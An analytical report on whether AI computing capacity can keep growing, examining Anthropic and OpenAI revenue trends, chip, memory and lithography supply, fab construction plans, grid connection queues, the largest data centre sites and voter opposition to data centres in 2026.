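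| Period in 2026 | Anthropic, annual rate | OpenAI, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | $9 billion | about $21 billion |
| Second quarter | $46 billion | $27 billion |
| End of September or October | $81 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of November | | about $50 billion |

Anthropic's rate rose ninefold in about ten months to reach the October figure in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Most of the rise came from customers spending more. Those already paying Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about 10 times as much a year later, mainly on its programming agent, Claude Code. But among 85,000 businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely changed since July, at 45%. If that holds more widely, further growth depends on existing customers finding more work for agents.

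Anthropic's spending on computing has grown more slowly than its revenue. The spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and is growing about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). This would happen if Anthropic were selling all the capacity it could get, but also if better software let each chip serve more customers.

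OpenAI's revenue has grown less steadily. Semafor put its run rate at about $25 billion in April, and Gizmodo reports revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. The run rate then nearly doubled by the end of September, when OpenAI released GPT-6. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan.

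Nobody quoted in the reports blames OpenAI's stall on a shortage of chips, though one could hold back sales. According to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, the original Wall Street Journal story as carried by Hindustan Times, customers increased their spending less than OpenAI had expected, in large part because GPT-6.2 disappointed them. OpenAI points to its advertising business, which has reached $3 billion a year, and its enterprise sales, whose run rate doubled in the third quarter.

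The stall looks less serious against older forecasts. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and about $30 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. Revenue for 2026 will exceed $31 billion if the third quarter at least matched the second and the fourth matches the current run rate. But OpenAI made its compute commitments expecting continued growth, so a long plateau would leave it with capacity it could not pay for or fill.

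Some of the missing growth may have gone to competitors. Forlini cites OpenRouter data showing Google's new Neon model gaining share. Exponential View estimates that AI industry revenue reached $345 billion a year in October, 4.2 times the level a year earlier. By that estimate, revenue grew faster than the world's compute, which fits a shortage better than a glut. The total may count some money twice, once when a customer pays a developer and again when the developer pays for its computing.

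### Subsidised use

Some of the apparent demand might disappear if users had to pay the full cost of their use. Only about 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users have a subscription, and OpenAI loses a great deal of money. But people who chat with a free model use relatively little compute. Understanding AI reports that only 0.7% of individual users ran OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, in July, but it accounted for 16.5% of the tokens individuals used. The average Codex user therefore consumed about 28 times as many tokens as the average individual who didn't use it. Among enterprise users, Codex accounted for 63% of tokens. Any large subsidy probably goes to heavy users of agents on fixed-price subscriptions.

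Sales through programming interfaces, where customers pay by the token, seem to cover the cost of running the models. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of that revenue after those costs. Anthropic's revenue is now well above its compute bill. Such margins may or may not be enough to repay the investment. OpenAI also cut some prices soon after launching its GPT-5.6 models in the summer, which suggests it had capacity to spare, unless the new models were cheaper to run.

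### Double ordering

Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need, or to place the same order with several suppliers. Orders then exceed real demand, and buyers cancel the surplus as soon as supply improves.

Double ordering may be happening in China, where customers have ordered more than 6 million of a graphics card that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. Nvidia could reportedly make about 3 million in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* doesn't call this double ordering, and the need may be real, since Chinese demand for AI chips this year far exceeds 5 million and supply is at most 3.5 million. But the order total doesn't show how many cards customers would still want if they could get all they ordered.

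Hoarding of rented capacity is easier to see. At a November trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, according to NOWnews. Some sellers were AI companies trying to transfer capacity they had already agreed to rent. They had evidently contracted for more than they could use, or could no longer afford it.

This weakens Redpoint's argument about commitments made before construction. A contract shows that a customer expected to need the capacity when it signed, but some contracts are easy to cancel. Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029, but after an initial period, both Anthropic and Google can end their SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice. Several data-centre owners may also be relying on the same few customers. If OpenAI or Anthropic cut its plans, many commitments would shrink at the same time.

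### Efficiency

Better software can create capacity without new chips. Microsoft, which rents out AI computing, calls scarce hardware a hard cap on its industry's growth. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method used at the company. When short and long requests share chips, the long ones delay the short ones and fill the memory. Microsoft sorted requests by length and sent each group to its own chips. The chips for short requests could then handle batches 14 times as large as the chips for long requests could. This roughly halved the number of chips needed for one region's traffic at its busiest hour.

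If demand grows between 6.7-fold and 10-fold a year, it makes up for one such halving in about four months. But such gains keep coming. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If total capacity grew at that rate and software doubled every chip's output each year, the supply of tokens would grow 6.6-fold a year, almost exactly as fast as Google's traffic.

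Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them, as they have so far. Epoch AI expects ordinary users to move to small, efficient models in a shortage, leaving the largest models for work such as programming that justifies a high price. Owners of large clusters could then keep them fully booked as long as customers saw enough extra value in the best models. But OpenAI's customers held back in the autumn when they thought a new model was not much better.

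## Whether enough chips and memory can be made

Customers can rent computing power only on chips that factories have already made. According to Epoch AI, logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging have all been scarce since 2023, to varying degrees at different times.

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, defined here as the 3- and 5-nanometre generations. These wafers are used for phone and PC processors as well as AI chips. TSMC also packages nearly all AI chips, because its CoWoS process allows denser wiring between dies and memory than conventional packaging does.

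HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in commercial quantities. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon told Tom's Hardware, for *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, that a gigabyte of HBM takes three or four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

Output of these components rises slowly because a chipmaker first needs a cleanroom, a nearly dust-free hall, and then machines that are slow to arrive. The research firm Omdia found that the equipment makers are also short of capacity, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new process takes more than five years from development to high-volume production. Adding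 a factory for an existing process takes less time. For example, the extra 3-nanometre factory that TSMC announced in October 2026 should start production in the first half of 2028.

### Who used the components

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component went to the four largest US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers started from estimated chip sales and assumed that components went into each chip 8 to 10 weeks before its sale. They added chips made but not yet sold. They then multiplied the number of chips by the wafers, packaging and memory each one needs, allowing for defective parts, and compared the result with world supply.

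They had to estimate supply too, because TSMC publishes its revenue from each process but not the number of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which cost roughly $20,000 each:

**$8 billion ÷ $20,000 per wafer ÷ TSMC's 90% share ≈ 445,000 wafers worldwide**

| Component | Growth in world supply, 2024 to 2025 | Four designers' share, 2025 | Highest quarterly share |
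|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | about 2.1-fold | about 87% | 99%, early 2025 |
| HBM, by value | about 1.9-fold | about 90% | 97%, late 2025 |
| Leading-edge wafers | about 1.5-fold | about 11% | |

Different versions of the estimate put the wafer share between 10% and 12%. The annual figures are fairly reliable. For example, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of the 2025 HBM supply at 69%, and TrendForce, a market research firm, puts it at 68%. The quarterly figures depend more on guesses about companies' inventories. Designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Microsoft, Meta and Huawei, may have used some of the supply that the four designers did not.

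The four designers' spending on components more than doubled in a year, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase:

| Spending, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| Packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Logic | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

Memory rose from half of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. These figures exclude servers, networks and buildings.

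### Why the bottleneck moves

Packaging ran short first. The four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC expanded that capacity from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 a year later, and the share the designers used fell to about 85%.

More packaging capacity let designers finish more chips, which increased demand for memory. Newer chips also needed more memory each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 3.6 times the H100's 80. US export controls had recently cut off Chinese buyers, who stockpiled HBM in late 2024, but the new chips soon used up the supply this freed.

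AI chip designers can ease a shortage of wafers by outbidding other customers. AI chips use only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers, so designers could double their supply by taking another tenth of the total from makers of phones and PCs. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers together. The shift has begun. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones for 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

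TSMC doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder, however. Wei said the company works with its customers to divide up the wafers. He also said it would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. This gives phone makers some protection, and AI designers will probably gain wafers more slowly than their budgets alone would allow.

HBM offers no such reserve, because AI chips already use almost all of it. Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and have done so, but a wafer yields much less HBM than ordinary DRAM. The 288 gigabytes of HBM in one B300 use wafers that could have supplied about 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, so switching too many lines would leave data centres short of that instead, and a lasting increase in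 supply requires new plants.

Executives disagree about which component is scarcest now. On a January earnings call, Wei said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier (TSMC (2026)). In July he said packaging was again tight enough to limit his customers' growth. Micron's president, Manish Bhatia, called memory "the chief constraint in AI" in September, according to The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (2026).

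Wei and Bhatia each sell the component they described as scarce, but the evidence of a shortage is stronger for memory. SK Hynix says demand for its HBM is twice what it can supply (Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026)). Its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting orders still under discussion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

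### What the shortage has done to memory prices

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce expected another 55% to 60% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). Together, the two rises would multiply the price by about 2.3 in six months (1.475 × 1.575).

Memory prices were still rising in the third quarter, when SK Hynix's average DRAM price went up by more than 25% (Hardwareluxx, *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden*, 2026). The company's operating profit was 80% of its revenue (SK hynix, 2026).

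Other buyers have had to cut back. Smartphone production keeps shrinking, and PC makers are fitting smaller drives to save money, according to TrendForce's analysis in UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026). PC makers may get less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026 because suppliers are moving more capacity to servers.

DRAM price increases are now getting smaller. TrendForce forecasts a rise of 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, then smaller rises in the first half of 2027 and still smaller ones in the second half, at 0% to 5% a quarter (EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026)). Prices would rise by 8% to 31% over the whole of 2027.

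Slower rises in memory prices don't prove that supply has caught up. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026) reports that long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of the memory that the big North American cloud companies buy, and that PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay. Industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. They may mean the supply left for customers without long-term contracts. They can hardly mean total output, since SK Hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the last quarter of 2026.

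Expensive memory also reduces how much computing power a dollar buys. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, 288 gigabytes would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. Epoch AI estimates that an entire Nvidia H200 chip cost about $3,480 to make.

Rising capital expenditure can therefore overstate the growth in computing power. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that large cloud companies will raise their capital expenditure by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. On these figures, spending on everything else would fall by about 9% in 2027.

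That seems too extreme, given how fast TSMC expects its own sales to grow. The bank Macquarie puts memory at only about a third of spending on AI data centres, though it expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027 (UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026)). Even if memory is only a third of spending, a doubling of its price would use up much of the next year's extra spending.

### Lithography machines

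Logic and memory makers both depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML shipped 44 of the standard model in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026. It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028, which would mean about 85 and then 110 machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML expects even that to fall short of demand and is looking for ways to make more in 2028.

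A rough calculation gives the number of AI chips one machine can support. The current model exposes up to 230 wafers an hour, but each wafer has to go through many times, once for every exposure its design requires. Suppose a machine works 70% of the time and a 3-nanometre wafer needs 20 exposures:

**230 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 70% ÷ 20 exposures ≈ 70,000 finished wafers a year**

In 2025 the four designers used about 420,000 leading-edge wafers, while the industry sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents. That is about 30 per wafer, so one machine can support about 2.1 million H100-equivalents a year. The 65 machines of 2026 could support almost 140 million if they all made AI logic, several times the 30 million or so the industry will probably sell this year. But memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's system sales by value in the third quarter, and logic makers also use the machines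 for phone and PC chips.

If sales of AI chips keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about 190 million H100-equivalents in 2028. At 30 H100-equivalents per wafer, making them would occupy about 90 lithography machines full time, or 45 if designers get twice as much computing power from each wafer by then. ASML plans to make about 150 machines in 2026 and 2027 together, and chipmakers already have many others, so lithography does not rule out this growth.

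However, those chips would need 3.2 million to 6.3 million leading-edge wafers, compared with a world supply of 3.8 million in 2025. If supply grows 30% a year, it will reach about 8.4 million in 2028, and AI's share would have to rise from 11% to between 38% and 75%. By then, AI designers would have taken most of the wafers they could hope to win from other customers. After that, wafers would be in the position HBM is in now, and output could grow only as fast as new fabs and better chips allowed.

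### What chipmakers are building

TSMC expects to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, compared with $101 billion in the previous three years combined. It is building about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Thirteen of the leading-edge and packaging fabs it plans over the next several years are in Taiwan. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, which adds capacity faster than building a new fab.

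NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) gives the dates that TSMC announced in October. They appear below with the memory makers' plans:

| Company | Project | When |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X memory plant | full capacity by end of 2026 |
| TSMC | 3-nanometre fab, Tainan | first half of 2027 |
| Micron | new sites in Japan and the US | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| TSMC | second Arizona fab | third quarter of 2027 |
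| TSMC | another 3-nanometre fab, Tainan | first half of 2028 |
| TSMC | second fab in Japan | 2028 |
| Micron | further cleanroom space | late 2028 and after |

Most of the dates in the table mark the start of production, but M15X's date is when it should be fully ramped up, and Micron's last date is when the space starts to become available. Bhatia acknowledged that a new factory takes a few more quarters to affect the market. Apart from M15X, the memory plants in the table can therefore add little supply before 2028. Micron's capital expenditure was $27.4 billion in its 2026 financial year and should exceed $50 billion in the next, but most of the latest increase will pay for construction that helps supply only from late 2028, as Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030.

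Construction times and fear of another glut are holding SK Hynix back, not a lack of money. It plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, more than TSMC's whole capital budget. Memory makers have gone through many booms and busts, in which high prices led them all to build and the new plants opened at about the same time. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware that companies don't want capacity they "can’t use seven or eight years from now".

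Double ordering also makes it hard for chipmakers to tell how much demand is real. Rasgon thinks most chip executives cannot see true demand at all. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about the size of TSMC's investment and that a mistake would be a disaster. By July he believed each customer was giving him an honest forecast, but that the forecasts added up to more than the market would need. This would happen if several companies each planned to win the same business.

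TSMC therefore plans for less than its customers ask for. It has also sent teams to the United States to check that data centres are under construction and will have power, so that its chips don't end up in storage (UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026)). But TSMC has become less cautious as demand has grown. It normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but TrendForce reported in April that the company is still adding capacity for 3-nanometre chips. Memory makers have also become less cautious, partly because customers are signing contracts of up to five years and, in Micron's case, paying cash deposits.

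### Growth so far

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Packaging output grew by about 107% in 2025, slightly above that range. The value of HBM rose by about 94%, within the range, though higher prices may explain part of the rise.

Packaging is growing more slowly in 2026. Epoch AI's capacity figures imply an increase of about 60% in the year's output, and a higher TrendForce projection implies about 80%. Computing power grows faster than this because chips improve:

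**growth in compute produced = growth in packaging output × growth in compute per packaged wafer**

In 2025 new compute grew 2.7-fold and packaging output 2.1-fold, so each packaged wafer carried about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. With the same improvement in 2026, new compute would grow 2.1- to 2.3-fold. So although packaging output is growing within or above the range that Epoch AI assumed, it may still be growing too slowly to sustain compute's recent growth of 2.5-fold a year.

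In January, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI chips would grow by 55% to 60% a year between 2024 and 2029. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% to 49% a year, and TSMC's share of what buyers pay stays the same, total computing power would grow by a factor of 2 to 2.4 a year. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the outlook had become stronger but declined to give a new number.

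Further ahead, chips may improve more slowly. TSMC's next major process, A14, should enter volume production in 2028, about three years after the 2-nanometre process it follows. It will use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed and fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area. Spread over three years, the power saving amounts to 10% to 13% more computing per watt each year, compared with a historical improvement of about 28% a year for AI chips. To match that rate, designers will have to get the rest from better layouts, closer links between chips and memory, or lower precision, which offers little further gain. Bhatia said that new generations of memory technology also bring diminishing returns, so more of the growth in memory output has to come from new buildings.

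### Signs that chips are the limit

If chips are the binding limit through 2028, data centres with working power connections will be partly empty while their owners wait for chips. Chips piling up in warehouses would instead point to a shortage of electricity or buildings. TSMC's teams have so far reported that cloud companies are ready for its chips, though TSMC has a commercial interest in that finding.

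Memory prices will be a useful test of demand once the new plants open in 2027. If prices stay high while shipments of HBM rise, buyers are still taking everything that factories can make. If prices fall while shipments stall, demand has weakened. If prices fall while shipments rise, the cause will be harder to identify, because supply may be catching up or buyers in other markets may have stopped buying.

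Rents for AI chips are a quicker way to check whether chip supply is limiting growth. A shortage of chips should slow sales growth towards a doubling each year and push up rents, especially for large clusters. If sales growth slows and those rents fall, the limit is what customers will pay.

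## Whether electricity and construction can keep up

Every chip needs a building and a power connection before anyone can use it. The main difficulty is that developers want very large blocks of electricity at a few sites within a year or two. The total amount is less of a problem, since data centres use about 5% of US electricity, and those built for AI probably about 2%, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. Most of the evidence concerns the United States, which had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

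### Queues, equipment and workers

Before a grid operator connects a large customer or a new power plant, engineers study how it will change the flow of power and which lines and substations need upgrading. A contract with a particular power plant doesn't remove the need for this study. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) explains that electricity flows along every connected path, so buying from one plant doesn't reserve a route to the buyer's building. The developer may want service in one or two years, while the utility needs several years to finish its studies, obtain transformers and build substations, according to *The New Large-Load Compact* (Obikwelu).

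| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Connection study by PJM, the largest US grid operator | about 2 years |
| New gas power plant, from investment decision to operation | at least 4 years |
| Delivery of a transformer | 4 to 5 years, up from 2 to 2.5 |
| Power plant's wait for a grid connection | median of 55 months in 2023, up from under 20 in 2005 |
| Construction of a very large AI data centre | under 2 years |

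The first two figures come from PJM, whose grid covers 13 states. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports the study time, as well as a shortfall of about 6.8 gigawatts in the region's electricity supply. The figure of four years for a gas plant, if things go well, is from a PJM white paper quoted in The Western Journal's *Nation's Largest Grid Operator Warns Drastic Measures Required*. The transformer times are from NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, the wait for power plants is from Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, and the construction time is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

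On 16 November 2026 PJM asked federal regulators to let it study power plants and large customers together, in a process that takes 12 months. It expects to open the first round of applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first results would then arrive around the end of 2028, and construction of any new lines would follow.

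Builders also need workers. About 3,000 people were working at OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts 56.7 gigawatts of data centres under construction in the United States. If they all needed as many workers per gigawatt as Abilene at the same time, they would need about 140,000 people. So far builders have found enough workers to expand quickly. NYU DRI reports that construction spending had reached $49.5 billion by April 2026, nearly four times the pace of a year earlier.

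The queues greatly overstate demand. In Texas, requests from large customers rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 474 gigawatts in June 2026, more than five times the state grid's record peak. When requests totalled 233 gigawatts, only about 7.5 gigawatts had connected, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. Developers apply to several utilities and build wherever they can get power first, as the economist Severin Borenstein explained in Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). The utility company Exelon expects only 22% of its 65-gigawatt pipeline to materialise.

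Speculative requests still delay real projects, because planners can't easily tell them apart. Texas designed its rules for 40 to 50 large requests at a time, but 225 arrived in 2025. The state now charges $100,000 per application and makes developers disclose duplicates. In Chicago the fee is $1 million, and Ohio makes developers of new data centres pay for at least 85% of the energy they say they will use, according to Power Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid*. Such rules reduce the number of requests but don't increase the supply of transformers. Borenstein thinks utilities couldn't get enough equipment even for the real demand.

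### The largest sites

Despite these waits, the largest AI data centres have grown very quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every 7 months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The record for power has doubled about every 10 months, or 2.3-fold a year. Newer chips do more work per watt, which accounts for the difference:

**growth in computing capacity ÷ growth in power = 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4**

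Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, which matches. But the agreement is partly circular, because Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips their owners usually buy. The 3.3-fold rate also rests on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates within the likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

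In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the five largest sites by power:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment, megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 0.77 million |

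Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to the power that computing equipment uses. The 99 sites in the database have a capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including overheads, though data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity.

These sites have mostly kept to schedule. In June, Epoch AI projected when each of the five would reach its next size, and by late November four had done so. The exception, Prometheus, had 770,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI had expected 1 million by October. The shortfall is within the usual error of the estimates. Smaller builders seem to be doing worse. According to NYU DRI, nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

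Plans for the next two years imply slower growth at single sites. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be the largest, with 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should have 1,925 megawatts that year, OpenAI's New Mexico campus 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion 1,632. Growth from 1,246 to 2,263 megawatts in about 18 months would be a 1.8-fold increase, compared with 3.5-fold if capacity doubled every 10 months.

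Computing capacity should rise faster than power but more slowly than before. Epoch AI expected in June that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.3-fold a year from Colossus 2's capacity today. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, so a company that builds unusually fast could exceed these figures.

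### What developers will pay for speed

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI modelled a site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, using grid power at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power, and the site runs at 71% of its capacity on average:

**1 million kilowatts × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year**

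The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, mostly for servers, and electricity is about 7% of the total. If the price of electricity doubled, computing would cost about 7% more. Power from new gas plants is more expensive than grid power but still costs far less than the chips it supplies.

Opening late costs a data centre far more than expensive electricity does. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million over its life, because its expensive chips lose value quickly. On Epoch AI's figures, such a site would pay about $59 million a year for electricity. If its electricity price doubled, the extra cost would take more than eight years to reach $500 million.

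Data centres can therefore outbid most other users. Power Magazine reports that electricity allocated to a chip factory Intel had planned near Columbus, Ohio, has gone to a Meta data centre instead.

### Ways around the grid

The fastest way to power a data centre has been to burn gas on site. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, opened its first Colossus data centre in 2024 with an 8-megawatt grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. Stargate Abilene also planned to start on its own gas power and connect to the grid later.

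Many companies have copied this approach, and there is now a queue for turbines too. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) reports that at least 12 manufacturers have orders of more than 400 megawatts for US data centres. South Korea's Doosan is supplying about 2 gigawatts to xAI. A new manufacturer needs seven to ten years to develop a turbine. Fuel cells are an alternative, but they cost more per unit.

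Other developers have restarted retired power plants or built beside working ones. Amazon bought a campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant, but federal regulators rejected a plan to send the campus more power directly from the plant, after utilities argued that other customers would have to cover the grid's fixed costs. Amazon now pays for power delivery as other customers do. In May 2026, Texas approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant, on condition that the campus can cut its power use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a request. McEntush concludes that neither approach truly freed developers from the grid.

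Cutting use at peak hours looks much cheaper. Grids are built to meet demand in their busiest hours, so they have plenty of spare capacity the rest of the time. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* cites a Duke University study that argued, for this reason, that the existing US system could power very large additions of data centres. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak hours.

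For Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site, 0.25% of the annual cost is about $21 million. Shutting down completely for 5% of the year would waste about $425 million, while a year's delay would cost roughly $5 billion if Carnegie's estimate scales up to a site of that size. The obstacles to accepting interruptions are mostly technical and contractual. Large training runs need steady power, and Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already accept interruptions if it were easy. PJM's November proposal includes a service for customers that do.

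Batteries can help a data centre through a short peak, but they run down after a few hours, so they can't replace a power plant. Splitting a training run between linked sites is cheap but doesn't reduce the power it uses. EPRI notes that developers have already synchronized data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

Money solves only some of a developer's problems in getting electricity. A rich developer can pay more for gas, build backup generators or sign the 12-year contracts that a utility in Ohio now requires, which Google was the first to accept. But it can't buy an earlier place in most connection queues or speed up an environmental review by paying more for electricity. Utilities have begun to favour projects they think can deliver dependable power soonest, according to pv magazine USA's *Interconnection queues cut across new renewable and fossil source timelines* (2026).

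### Electricity prices and local opposition

Many voters blame data centres for higher power bills. US electricity prices have risen about 10% since early 2024, according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, but the effect of data centres differs greatly by region. Between 2020 and 2025, states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales.

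In PJM's region, by contrast, wholesale prices were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or about 19 percentage points, to data centres. Borenstein estimates the effect on retail bills at 10% to 20%. Part of the reason is that PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, based on forecasts of demand. These payments rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $16.4 billion for 2027–28. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) explains that in such a market, forecasts can raise bills before anyone has built a data centre. Texas relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose about as much as the national average.

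Burning gas on site to generate power has also caused local problems. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's first Colossus site after the company installed turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls.

About three-quarters of US voters oppose a new data centre in their own community, according to the Associated Press's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Only about a quarter called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress in November 2026, but many winning candidates had campaigned on it. In the 34 governor's races the news agency had called, 32 winners supported stronger rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Restrictions also won in 44 of the 45 local referendums where counting was complete.

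By Cleanview's count, the sitting or incoming governors of nine states have either ordered a pause or pledged one. Those states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41% of the US total, and three states that changed hands account for most of it:

| State | Planned capacity, gigawatts | Position of the governor-elect |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 | moratorium until the legislature passes protections |
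| Ohio | 21.9 | moratorium until projects meet conditions |
| Georgia | 20.2 | pause on all new construction |

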